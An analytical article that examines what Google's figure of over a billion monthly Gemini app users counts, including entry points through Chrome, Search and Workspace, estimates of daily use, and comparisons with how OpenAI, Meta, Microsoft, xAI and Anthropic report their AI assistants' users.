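iPhone users could once also use Gemini in a tab of Google's search app. iDownloadBlog's *Gemini AI features pulled from the Google app* reported that Google removed that feature in February 2025 and showed a message telling people to download the separate Gemini app. Since then, iPhone users have been the clearest example of people who deliberately chose Gemini.

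In its August post, Google reported more than 100 million active Gemini users on iOS. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next* (2026) puts this at "over a tenth" of the total. But the iOS figure and the total are both minimums, so the real share could be a little below a tenth or well above it. If Google rounds both down to the nearest 50 million, as it may do with the total, the iOS share is between 9.5% and 15%.

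Google also reported "monthly users" for the whole app but only "active users" for iOS, without giving a period. If the iOS figure is weekly, the monthly iOS figure is higher, and so is the iOS share of monthly users.

The other 900 million people include some who use the website on a computer, some who have the Mac app, and Android owners who looked for the app and installed it themselves, so we can't assume they all came to Gemini because Android put it in front of them. iPhones are also a minority of the world's smartphones, so most of Gemini's phone users would probably be on Android even if Google gave the app no special place there.

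Some people use Gemini both on iOS and on other devices, such as someone with an iPhone who also uses the Gemini website on a Windows laptop. Subtracting the iOS figure from the total therefore leaves only the people who never used Gemini on iOS, which is fewer than the number who used it on other devices. If the iOS figure is monthly and below 150 million, at least 850 million people used Gemini on another kind of device that month.

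Sensor Tower's ratio doesn't give a usable estimate of how many of the 900 million people used only Android's system features. Applying it would give 450 to 600 million, but that would be right only if all 900 million used Android and behaved like Americans did in late 2025. Neither assumption is realistic, since the first would mean that nobody used only the website.

Even the iOS figure includes some people who did not find Gemini on their own. Google can promote Gemini to iPhone users in its search app, Gmail and Chrome, as it did with the message in the search app. Google's list of "Gemini Apps" includes Gemini in Chrome without limiting it to computers. If Google uses that list for its count, some of the 100 million may have used Gemini in the browser and never downloaded the app.

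## What do Chrome, Search and Workspace add to the count?

Chrome, Search and Gmail each have more than three billion users, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026). Google has put Gemini models into all three, and even a small share of their users would be large compared with the Gemini app's one billion. Whether those people add to the app's count depends on which Gemini product opens when they click. Google lists Gemini in Chrome among its "Gemini Apps", but not AI Overviews, AI Mode or the side panels in Gmail and Docs.

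### Chrome

Gemini in Chrome is an assistant for the web page a person is reading. On a computer, an "Ask Gemini" button at the top of the browser opens a panel beside the page, where the person can ask for a summary, draft an email or have a spoken conversation. Android Authority's reviewer had it compare gaming laptops across several open tabs. 9to5Google lists other ways to open it, including a keyboard shortcut, the Mac menu bar, the Windows system tray and the right-click menu.

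According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, people have to opt in the first time they use it, so a newcomer who clicks the button by mistake doesn't start a conversation. On many Android phones, a long press of the power button opens Gemini without this step.

The panel is closely tied to the Gemini app. Its menu lists people's recent Gemini chats. If a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google saves their conversations, any files they share and information from the sites they visit with Gemini in Gemini Apps activity, which also holds conversations from the phone app. Google logs the content of the web pages only temporarily and leaves it out of that record. Keep Activity is on by default for adults, so a conversation in Chrome is normally saved with the person's other Gemini conversations.

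Access to the panel also depends on access to the app. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions* (2026), the panel is available to people with personal accounts "who can access the Gemini app". For organisations, it is on by default unless an administrator has turned off either the Gemini app or Gemini in Chrome. This is consistent with Google seeing the panel as another way of using the app, although Pichai named the two separately in April.

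Google released Gemini in Chrome in stages, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. BGR's *You Can Use Google Gemini From Any Page In Chrome* reports that they needed Google AI Pro, at $20 a month, or AI Ultra, at $250. Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Coming to India, New Zealand and Canada* dates the US launch on Mac and Windows to September 2025 and the iPhone version to December. Windows Report's *Google's Gemini in Chrome Promo Takes Dig at Copilot, Tells Edge Users* puts the US launch in January 2026, probably because Google introduced the side panel that month.

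Google extended Gemini in Chrome to Canada, India and New Zealand in March 2026, according to its *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026). 9to5Google reports that Google added Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and other Asia-Pacific countries in April. Latin America, Africa and the Middle East followed in June. Google's country list also includes the United Kingdom but no EU member states. The feature works in Danish, Dutch, German and Estonian, so language does not explain their absence.

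Android phones were the last to get Gemini in Chrome. Gadget Hacks' *How Gemini in Chrome on Android Works* reported that from late June an icon in the browser's toolbar would open a panel over the page. In October, *Google is preparing to expand Gemini in Chrome on Android* (K, 2026) reported that the button was appearing on some devices in Canary, Chrome's experimental version, but not yet in the regular version. K took this as a sign that Google was preparing to release it in more regions. Many of Chrome's three billion users therefore had no Gemini button when Google announced the milestone in August.

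According to an earlier version of the help page, Google offered the feature only to people aged 18 or older who had signed in to Chrome, and not in Incognito mode. Google has since opened it to some younger users, but they can't hold spoken conversations or use auto browse, in which Gemini carries out steps on websites. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can also turn the feature off.

Chrome also has a shortcut to the Gemini website. When someone types "@gemini" in the address bar, presses Tab or Space and enters a question, Google redirects them to gemini.google.com for the reply. They are plainly using the Gemini app at that point, but they first have to know the shortcut or notice "Chat with Gemini" among the suggestions below the address bar.

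### Search

People see AI Overviews without asking for them, so the more than 2.5 billion monthly users presumably include many who scrolled past the summary. Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide in January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Counting everyone who receives text from a Gemini model would therefore give a total at least two and a half times the app's.

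AI Mode takes more initiative, because the searcher has to enter a conversation. Google has added many ways to do so:

- **From an AI Overview.** Since January 2026, searchers have been able to continue from the summary into an AI Mode conversation.
- **From Chrome on a phone.** MacRumors (2025) reported a new AI Mode button below the search bar, at first for people in the United States.
- **From an Android home screen.** 9to5Google found AI Mode in a new menu in the phone's search bar. The same menu appears in the Google app, including on iPhones.
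- **From a web address.** People can go straight to google.com/ai.

Chrome, Search and Workspace do not open the Gemini app. Chrome on an iPhone may now show one button for AI Mode and another for Gemini. Both buttons lead to a Gemini model, but Google reports use of AI Mode as use of Search.

AI Mode also keeps its own history, separate from Gemini Apps activity, and people can return to earlier AI Mode searches only if they have turned on a history setting for Search. Connections to other services are separate as well. Mistry and Araújo (2026) wrote in *Connect more of your apps to Search* that people could already connect services to the Gemini app and could now connect them to AI Mode too.

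Google has moved AI Overviews and AI Mode, its two Search features, closer together without merging either with the Gemini app. In July, Pichai described the two as "one seamless Search experience", then gave the app's figure under a separate heading. By then, AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, nine months after Google expanded it globally. Most people don't need to pay for AI Mode. PPC Land reported that Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode draw on a person's Gmail and photos, had reached nearly 200 countries and 98 languages, and that most users didn't need a subscription for it.

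Links from Search to the Gemini app are harder to find. The clearest was a switch at the top of the Google app, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google App Adds Toggle Between Search & Gemini* described in February 2024. The app opened in Search, and one tap on the Gemini logo changed it to a chat. After Google removed the switch from iPhones a year later, people who had relied on it had to get the Gemini app from the App Store. But Google's email about the change, which Thurrott's *Google App for iOS is Losing its Gemini Chatbot Integration* quotes, may have persuaded some people to install an app they had never heard of.

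Google has also advertised Gemini in Chrome, its browser feature, on its home page. Windows Report found a line under the search box that called it a "personal browsing assistant". Visitors using Microsoft's Edge browser saw a different line, which promised AI help "without switching tabs". Edge users who followed it would have to start using Chrome to use the feature.

Other home-page buttons keep people in Search. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page* reported a small test of buttons for creating images, asking about files and brainstorming. The buttons opened AI Mode, although people also use the Gemini app for all three tasks. Google has a commercial reason to keep people in Search, since it earns most of its Search revenue from advertising. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* also reports Pichai saying that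 people who use the AI features search more.

AI Mode may keep some people out of the app's count, because a student who gets help with an essay there has less reason to open Gemini. But the student may also come to like chatting with an AI and download the app later. The published totals can't show which happens more often, because both products grew quickly over the same period.

### Workspace

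Organisations pay for Workspace, but anyone with a free Google Account can use many of its programs, including Gmail and Docs. By May 2026, every Workspace program had at least one feature that ran on Gemini, according to 9to5Google's *Google on why it redesigned the Gmail and Workspace icons* (2026).

People with a work or school account may use Gemini in a side panel inside the program they are working in, or open the Gemini app itself with the same account. Google (2025) announced that the app would show the organisation's logo beside the user's profile picture on the web, or the word WORK or EDU if the administrator had not supplied a logo.

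Google stores side-panel conversations separately from Gemini Apps activity. Google's *Find & manage your Gemini in Workspace conversation history* says that a conversation in Gmail appears only in Gmail, not in Docs, and refers readers to different instructions for Gemini Apps. By default, Google keeps side-panel conversations from work and school accounts indefinitely but deletes Gemini Apps activity after 18 months.

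The button for the side panel is called "Ask Gemini", like the one in Chrome. Suppose Priya opens a long contract in Google Docs, using Chrome on her laptop. She may see one "Ask Gemini" button at the top of the document and another at the top of the browser. If she asks for a summary through the Docs button, the conversation goes into her Docs history, but if she uses the Chrome button, it goes into her Gemini Apps activity. The summaries may be much the same, because Gemini in Chrome can fetch the whole document from her Workspace account, not just the part on her screen. Of the two, only Gemini in Chrome is on Google's list of Gemini Apps.

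Until January 2025, most organisations had to buy Gemini as an extra. Google then included it in the standard Business and Enterprise plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan had cost $12 per employee per month without Gemini, or $32 with it, and the new price including Gemini was $14. The change covered the side panels and the Gemini app, so millions of employees gained access to both without their employers separately deciding to buy an AI assistant.

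Having access to the app doesn't make an employee an active user, since they may never open it. Gemini in Chrome may matter more at work than the panel does, because Google extended it to every Workspace plan and left it on by default. An employee could click the browser button and become a Gemini Apps user without intending to try the app.

### Subscriptions, students and phone operators

Google also draws people to Gemini by giving away its paid plans. In August 2025 it offered university students in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil a free year of AI Pro. The plan includes stronger models in the Gemini app, more online storage and AI features in other Google products.

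The largest such offer may be in India. At the end of October 2025, Google and Reliance, the group that owns the mobile operator Jio, announced that Jio customers could have AI Pro free for 18 months. They valued the offer at 35,100 rupees, or about $400, per customer. It began with people aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, and in November Jio opened it to all customers on those plans. Customers claim it in Jio's app and link it to a Google Account.

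Claiming the offer doesn't make someone a monthly user. A customer may want only the two terabytes of storage, or claim the plan because it is free and then forget about it. Others were already using the free version of Gemini, so upgrading them didn't increase the total. The offer adds to the count only when someone who would not otherwise have used Gemini that month opens the app.

The Jio offer came too late to have helped the app reach the 650 million users Pichai reported in October 2025, but it could have contributed to every later figure. Customers who claimed it at the start won't have to pay until the spring of 2027. Those who then decline to pay can keep using the free app and remain in the monthly count, so the end of the free period will test Google's subscription revenue more than its number of users.

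### Direct and indirect additions

A host product can add to the Gemini app's total directly or indirectly. It adds a user directly if someone's only Gemini session that month takes place inside the product and Google counts that session. It adds a user indirectly if it leads someone to the app, where Google counts them as usual. The Next Web could therefore exclude AI Mode, Gmail and Docs from the billion and still name Search, Chrome and Workspace as sources of those users.

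| Route | Direct addition | Indirect addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Plausible: it is on Google's list and shares the app's activity record | Supported: Chrome's address bar has a shortcut to the Gemini website |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Contradicted by Google's separate figures | Weak: most links keep people in Search |
| Side panels in Gmail and Docs | Unlikely: they are off the list and keep separate histories | Possible, but without direct evidence |
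| Work and school plans | Probable when people use the app itself | Supported: the plans give employees access to the app |
| Student and operator offers | None: holding a subscription is not use | Plausible: a free plan is a reason to try the app |

The indirect effects in the table are evidence that people can reach the Gemini app through these services, but they don't show how many do. Google has published no figures for visits through the "@gemini" shortcut or for new users who came from a Workspace plan.

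Of the three, only Chrome could plausibly add many users to the count directly. Suppose 5% of its three billion users, or 150 million people, used the Gemini panel in a given month, and two-thirds of them also used Gemini elsewhere. If Google counts the panel, the other 50 million would be in the total only because of Chrome. That equals the entire increase from 950 million users in July to one billion in August. The 5% and two-thirds are invented, and 5% may be too high because many Chrome users can't open the panel yet.

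Judging by the timing, Gemini in Chrome could explain part of the app's growth. Google brought the Chrome panel to India, Indonesia, Brazil and dozens of other countries between March and June 2026, while the app was growing from 750 million users towards a billion. But the app's largest jump came earlier, between July and October 2025, when Gemini in Chrome was available only in the United States and, for much of that time, only to paying subscribers. It can therefore account for very little of that increase.

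## How often do monthly users return?

Google does not publish daily or weekly user numbers for the Gemini app. In July 2026, Pichai said that daily users had tripled in a year, but he didn't give the number. The latest public daily count is for March 2025, when Gemini had 35 million daily users, a tenth of its monthly total. Together, these figures suggest that more than 100 million people were using the app on an average day by July 2026.

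### What a monthly total leaves open

Take a product with 1,000 monthly users, counted over 28 days. Of these people, 100 use it every day, 300 use it once a week and 600 use it once in the whole period. If the occasional visits fall evenly across the 28 days, the averages are:

| How often they use it | Monthly users | Average weekly users | Average daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
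| Once a week | 300 | 300 | about 43 |
| Once in 28 days | 600 | 150 | about 21 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | about 164 |

All 300 people in the second group appear in every weekly count, but only a seventh of them come on any one day. The 600 one-time visitors are spread over 28 days, so 150 of them come each week and about 21 each day.

The daily-to-monthly ratio here is 16.4%, so the average monthly user used the product on 4.6 of the 28 days (16.4% × 28). That average describes these users poorly, since nobody in the example came on five days. The people who came every day are 10% of users but account for 61% of the days of use, while one-time visitors are 60% of users and account for 13%.

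By the same arithmetic, a billion monthly users of the Gemini app could mean anywhere from about 36 million to one billion users on an average day, and from 250 million to one billion in an average week. The low figures apply if each person used the app on only one day out of 28, and the high figures apply if everyone used it every day.

Google has not said that it counts Gemini's monthly users over 28 days, but it has used that period for a related product. The US Justice Department has published an internal Google slide from October 2024, with many numbers redacted. In the slide's notes, Google defined the monthly users of Google Assistant as "L28>0", which presumably means people who used Assistant on at least one of the last 28 days. If Google instead counts Gemini's monthly users over a 31-day month, the lower limit for its daily users would be 32 million.

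### The figures from the antitrust hearing

The only pairs of monthly and daily figures for Gemini come from the hearing in April 2025. According to Schoon, who credits The Information with the original report, Gemini had 90 million monthly and 9 million daily users in October 2024, and 350 million monthly and 35 million daily users in March 2025. Daily users were 10% of monthly users both times, so the average monthly user used Gemini on 2.8 days out of 28.

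Gemini gained 260 million monthly users and 26 million daily users between those dates. The simplest explanation is that new users returned about as often as existing users.

A ratio of 10% is consistent with very different habits. All 350 million users might have used Gemini on two or three days each, or 23 million might have used it every day and the other 327 million on only one day. The number of weekly users could have been from 88 million, if each person's days of use all fell in the same week, to 245 million, if they fell in different weeks.

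Sissie Hsiao, who had led the Gemini team, testified in the case about the daily figure for October 2024. According to the summary of her testimony in the U.S. Department of Justice's (2025) proposed findings, unique users were those who had logged in to their Google Account through the Gemini app. This is the closest thing to a public definition, but it is unclear whether users also had to send a prompt to be counted.

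By the time of the hearing, people could use Gemini without signing in. If Google now counts signed-out users by browser, someone who clears their cookies after every visit could be counted as several one-time users. That would raise the monthly total more than the daily average and lower the ratio of daily to monthly users.

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* presumed that the court figures left out voice input on Android. Evidence in the case suggests that they included it. Hsiao described holding the power button and saying "Hey Google" as ways to open the Gemini app. In the October 2024 notes, Google also listed the switch from Assistant as an opportunity to add monthly Gemini users, so it evidently expected to count people who only want to set a kitchen timer.

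The notes also help explain how often such people might return. Google's estimate of the opportunity covered anyone who had used Assistant at least once in 28 days on a suitable device, except certain "power users" whose needs Gemini couldn't yet meet, such as people who played music through Spotify. Google was therefore planning to move many occasional users while leaving some of the most frequent ones on Assistant. This would have lowered Gemini's ratio at first. The final removal of Assistant in September 2026 may have raised it, if the remaining power users stayed with Gemini.

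Some of the early growth in daily use may also have come from the switch. According to the notes, daily users had doubled in less than four months, and a large share of the growth came from Indonesia, India and the Philippines. Google was already moving Assistant users to Gemini in Indonesia and the Philippines. But the notes also mention students returning to school and broad growth elsewhere, and they don't show how much each factor contributed.

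### Google's estimates for ChatGPT

Google's data from the hearing also covered OpenAI's ChatGPT. TipRanks' *Gemini’s User Growth Is Revealed as Google (GOOGL) Testifies in Antitrust Case* reports estimates of 600 million monthly and 160 million daily users. Daily users were therefore about 27% of monthly users, which means the average monthly user used ChatGPT on about seven and a half days out of 28.

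These are one company's estimates of a rival's users, so they are less trustworthy than Google's figures for its own product. Even if the daily estimate were 40 million too high, ChatGPT's ratio would be 20%, twice Gemini's.

In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) cited Google's estimates of daily queries for 28 March 2025, which were roughly 140 million for the Gemini app and 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. Dividing these by the number of daily users gives about 4 queries per person for Gemini and 7.5 for ChatGPT.

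| March 2025 | Gemini | ChatGPT (Google's estimate) | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 350 million | 600 million | 1.7 times |
| Daily users | 35 million | 160 million | 4.6 times |
| Daily queries | 140 million | 1.2 billion | 8.6 times |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini looks modest in monthly users but very large in queries, because its users returned more often and asked more on the days they used it. These figures are more than a year and a half old, so they can't show how the two products compare now.

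### Daily users tripled in a year

In July 2026, Pichai said the app's daily users had tripled. Monthly users had grown by a factor of about 2.1, from about 450 million a year earlier to 950 million. The ratio of daily to monthly users had therefore risen to about 1.4 times its earlier level (3 ÷ 2.1).

Google has not published the starting point we need to turn this into a number of people. If the ratio was still 10% in July 2025, the app would have had 45 million daily users then and 135 million a year later, when the ratio would have been about 14%. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

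| Assumption about July 2025 | Daily users, July 2025 | Daily users, July 2026 | Ratio, July 2026 | Days of use out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in daily users since March | 35 million | 105 million | 11% | 3.1 |
| Ratio still 10% | 45 million | 135 million | 14% | 4.0 |
| Ratio already 15% | 68 million | 203 million | 21% | 6.0 |

All three rows are illustrations, but the first is useful as a cautious minimum. Monthly users rose by about 100 million between March and July 2025, so daily users are unlikely to have fallen. If they didn't fall, and Google counted them the same way throughout, tripling them gives at least 105 million.

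The factor of 1.4 is also approximate. If Google rounds its monthly figures down to the nearest 50 million, monthly users could have grown by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2, and the ratio by a factor of 1.35 to 1.6. "Tripling" is probably rounded too.

On any of these assumptions, the average monthly user was returning more often than a year before. Existing users may have come more often, newcomers may have been more frequent users, or both, but the combined average doesn't show which.

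### Requests grew faster than users

At Google's conference in May 2026, Pichai said that daily requests to Gemini had grown more than seven times in a year, while monthly users had gone from 400 million to over 900 million. Daily requests per monthly user had therefore roughly tripled.

Daily users tripled over nearly the same period, from July to July instead of May to May. If the two-month difference doesn't matter much, requests per daily user rose about 2.3 times. Requests per monthly user increased partly because people visited more often, but mostly because they made more requests on the days they used the app.

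Much of the growth came early in that year. Google (2025) reported that queries tripled from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, while monthly users rose by less than half. The average user was therefore sending about twice as many queries. A plausible cause is Nano Banana, the image model Google released in the third quarter, because people often need several attempts to edit a picture. In February 2026, Alphabet again reported "significantly higher engagement per user", especially since the launch of Gemini 3, but didn't say how it measured engagement.

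Multiplying the court's figure of 140 million daily queries in March 2025 by seven gives a rough estimate of nearly a billion a day for May 2026, or about one for each monthly user. The true number may be higher, because the app had probably grown between March and May 2025. It could also differ if Google's "requests" include things that its "queries" did not.

Requests are a less reliable sign of a person's interest than they used to be. Pichai has promoted Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for people, as one of the app's new features. An agent can take many steps to complete one instruction, and Google has not said whether it counts the instruction as one request or counts each step.

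### The figures Google keeps private

Google has not released a daily or weekly total for the app's users since the milestone. The facts it published in August included a daily number of images but not of people. Rijo found no figure for daily use in Alphabet's October results documents either. If the 14% from the illustration still applied, a billion monthly users would mean about 140 million on an average day.

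The one other daily statistic in Pichai's July remarks was that the number of people creating videos in the app on a given day had risen 40% since May, when Google launched Omni, a model that makes video. He didn't give the number itself, so the increase could be from 1 million to 1.4 million or from 10 million to 14 million.

Google also doesn't publish retention, the share of people who use the app in one period and return in a later one. Suppose the app had one billion users in both September and October. They could be the same people, or 300 million could have left while 300 million others arrived. In the second case, Google would have to keep finding new users to maintain that total.

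The daily-to-monthly ratio doesn't measure retention. A student who uses Gemini every day in May and stops after an exam raises May's ratio but doesn't return in June. Someone who uses it once a month for years lowers the ratio each month, even though Google has kept them as a user.

Google tracks figures like these internally. The October 2024 notes give a seven-day rolling average of daily users, which evens out the difference between weekdays and weekends. They also list the number of paying subscribers, the number of people on free trials, the share of trials that led to a paid subscription, and the retention of paying subscribers. All these numbers are redacted. Even unredacted, the retention figure wouldn't show how many free users came back.

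The nearest published figure for subscribers is Alphabet's total for paid subscriptions across its consumer services, including YouTube Premium and Google One, which sells online storage. Alphabet reported more than 325 million in February 2026, up from more than 300 million in October 2025. Some of these subscribers may never use Gemini, and one person can hold more than one subscription.

Google may have kept the number of Gemini subscribers private partly because it would have revealed the app's revenue. At the time of the hearing, Gemini had one paid consumer plan, at $20 a month, and Hsiao testified that multiplying the number of subscribers by $20 would give the approximate monthly subscription revenue. Google now sells plans at several prices, which makes the calculation harder, but a subscriber count would still help outsiders estimate the app's revenue.

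## How do rival companies count their users?

OpenAI reports ChatGPT's weekly users, while Google reports the Gemini app's monthly users. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI put its weekly total at 1.2 billion. A month later, Google's monthly total was still "over 1 billion". Anyone who uses a product in a week is also a monthly user, so ChatGPT very probably still had more users. Meta claims a billion monthly users for its assistant, Meta AI, but that figure includes people who use it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook.

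### OpenAI

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. CTV News reported 900 million for late February 2026.

OpenAI then described its next milestones in four different ways:

- On 31 July, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's models reached "more than one billion active users". She gave no period.
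- On 6 August, in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the company wrote that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, again without a period.
- On 8 September, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, wrote that OpenAI's products reached more than one billion weekly active users.
- On 29 September, in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its developer conference, the company mentioned "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

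The July wording is the loosest because people "reached" by OpenAI's models could include customers of other companies that build software on them, as Shopify does with Gemini models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* gave a narrower scope: ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks for office workers.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum said ChatGPT had passed one billion monthly users "some time ago" and one billion weekly users in July, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT and Gemini both just passed 1 billion users*. The Next Web reported that she declined to say how many monthly users it had by then.

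If McCallum was right, ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in the last days of July. On 29 July, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* cited a report by The Information, based on company data, that ChatGPT was still approaching that number. OpenAI had hoped to reach it by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

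The word "collective" leaves some doubt about whether all 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT. OpenAI used the word in a sentence about developers launching their own software inside ChatGPT, which suggests that it meant ChatGPT's audience. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also gave the figure for ChatGPT alone, and reported more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex. Even if the 1.2 billion included those 35 million, and none of them used ordinary ChatGPT, about 1.17 billion people would remain.

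OpenAI's headline figures include business accounts. Samaa TV reported that the 700 million weekly users in August 2025 covered the free version and the Plus, Pro, Enterprise, Team and Edu plans. But OpenAI Signals, the public dataset from the company's research on how people use ChatGPT, includes only plans that individuals manage themselves: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. A chart based on Signals leaves out many of the office workers and students in the weekly total.

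The study that OpenAI announced in *How people are using ChatGPT* also covered consumer use. Unlike OpenAI's announcements, it explained how users were counted. Chatterji and colleagues counted signed-in users by login and signed-out users by browser cookie, and they warned that the result would be somewhat higher than the actual number of people.

If Anna used ChatGPT with her personal and work accounts and on the library computer, the researchers would count her twice, once for the personal account and once for the library browser. OpenAI's headline total could also include her work account, making her three users. OpenAI may remove some of these duplicates before it publishes a total, but the study shows that the number of users is not the same as the number of people for ChatGPT either.

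The EU's Digital Services Act sets a stricter definition of a user for ChatGPT's search feature. Online search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU, counting only people who submit a query and are shown results. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the feature over the six months to September 2025. That figure excludes people who used ChatGPT only for other tasks, such as rewriting an email.

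### Meta

Meta is the closest parallel to Google because it put its assistant into apps that billions of people already used. In May 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had one billion monthly active users across the company's apps (NBC DFW, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*). Meta had released a separate Meta AI app only the month before, so most of those people had presumably used the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

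Japan Today's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* reports that it was unclear how many of Meta AI's users had looked for the chatbot and how many had come across it in another feature. The headline also gives the number of users as the number of uses. If a billion people each used Meta AI five times a month, they would use it five billion times.

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that "more than a billion monthly actives" used Meta AI and that 3.5 billion people used at least one of the company's apps every day. The first figure is less impressive beside the second, because Meta could reach a billion if fewer than three in ten of its daily users tried the assistant once a month.

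In August 2024 Meta gave monthly and weekly figures together, which Google has not done for Gemini. Meta AI had more than 400 million monthly and 185 million weekly users, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt 200 million weekly users*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Fewer than half of its monthly users therefore used it in a given week.

More recently, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the number of people interacting with Meta AI each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model. He gave neither the starting number nor the current total. Pichai also left out the starting number when he said that Gemini's daily users had tripled. Zuckerberg added that people used Meta AI most on WhatsApp.

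Meta's newest figure is for a different product, Muse, a personal AI agent it launched in August. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. This is a count of sign-ups, so it includes people who opened an account and never came back.

Google's count for the Gemini app is narrower than Meta's for Meta AI because it leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Android overlay is a closer match for Meta AI in WhatsApp, since people can use either without opening the assistant's own app. Meta counts people who use Meta AI in WhatsApp, but Google has not said whether it counts people who use Gemini through the overlay.

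### Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has given both a narrow figure and a broad one, as Google once did for Google+. In October 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that its Copilot assistants had more than 150 million monthly active users and that AI features across all its products had more than 900 million. Even the narrow figure includes users of Copilots for office workers, programmers and security staff, as well as users of the consumer chatbot that competes with Gemini.

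xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, said in January 2026 that the Grok app and the social network X had about 600 million monthly active users between them. Most of these people may use only X, so the figure reveals almost nothing about Grok.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells mainly to businesses and has tended to describe its growth in terms of business customers. In September 2025 it reported more than 300,000 of them. One customer may be a single programmer or a bank with 50,000 employees, so the number of users can't be calculated from that figure.

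The table gives these companies' figures beside Google's. Only the figures for Gemini, ChatGPT and Muse date from the second half of 2026.

| Company and product | Figure | Date | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini app | Over 1 billion users | October 2026 | Month | The app; Google has not said whether the Android overlay and Chrome count |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | 1.2 billion users | September 2026 | Week | ChatGPT, possibly with Codex and ChatGPT Work |
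| Meta: Meta AI | Over 1 billion users | October 2025 | Month | The assistant in all of Meta's apps |
| Meta: Muse | Over 10 million people with accounts | October 2026 | Since launch | United States and Canada |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Over 150 million users | October 2025 | Month | Consumer and workplace assistants |
| xAI: Grok | About 600 million users | January 2026 | Month | Grok and X combined |
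| Anthropic: Claude | Over 300,000 business customers | September 2025 | Not a usage count | Organisations and other business buyers |

### Has Gemini drawn level with ChatGPT?

The Next Web objected to treating Gemini and ChatGPT as equals because Google's billion users were monthly and OpenAI's were weekly. Some news stories in August 2026 had presented them that way. tbreak's *ChatGPT and Gemini both cross 1 billion users* said the milestone put Google's chatbot "alongside OpenAI's at the top of the AI race", although it added that ChatGPT was still ahead.

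The objection is correct, because Gemini's billion monthly users could equal a billion weekly users only if every one of them used it every week. In July the average monthly user probably used Gemini on three to six days out of 28, and many people must have used it only once.

By the end of September, ChatGPT's weekly total was probably higher than Gemini's monthly total. If OpenAI and Google count users by the same rule, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users mean at least 1.2 billion monthly users. Gemini gained about 250 million monthly users in the six months to August, or roughly 40 million a month. At that pace, it would have had about 1.07 billion on 29 September. It would have needed to grow about three times as fast to reach 1.2 billion by then.

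ChatGPT's monthly total must also be higher than its weekly one, since some people use it only once or twice a month. The best available evidence of the difference is from March 2025, when OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users and Google estimated that ChatGPT had 600 million monthly users. If the monthly total were still 20% higher, ChatGPT would have had about 1.44 billion monthly users in September 2026. This figure is rough because it combines OpenAI's count with Google's estimate and depends on usage habits not having changed.

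By the same method, a billion monthly Gemini users would mean about 830 million weekly users if they returned as often as ChatGPT's users did in March 2025, or about 460 million if they returned as often as Meta AI's did in August 2024. Meta AI may be the better comparison, since it and Gemini both reach people through products they already use.

All of this assumes that the two companies count in the same way. If they don't, we can no longer conclude that ChatGPT has at least 1.2 billion monthly users by Google's rule. Several differences could matter:

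- OpenAI may count more duplicates. If one in six of its 1.2 billion weekly users were a second account or browser, and Google had no duplicates at all, the weekly total would represent only a billion people.
- Google may count people who never open the Gemini app, such as someone who sets a timer through the Android overlay. ChatGPT has no such position on most phones, so a count of people who open each app would widen its lead.
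- One company may count a visit, while the other requires a prompt.

Duplicates are the most serious of these problems for ChatGPT's lead, but they are unlikely to erase it. Some people also use Gemini through second accounts or without signing in, so Google's total probably contains duplicates too. Even if one in six of ChatGPT's weekly users were removed as duplicates, it would still have as many users in a week as Gemini had in a month when Google announced its milestone.

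In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, which it did not name. It also claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both claims about time can be true only if the apps below second place account for very little of it. The comparison probably leaves out assistants inside other apps, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, and may miss requests to Gemini through the Android overlay, so it is better evidence about standalone apps and websites than about all use of the assistants.

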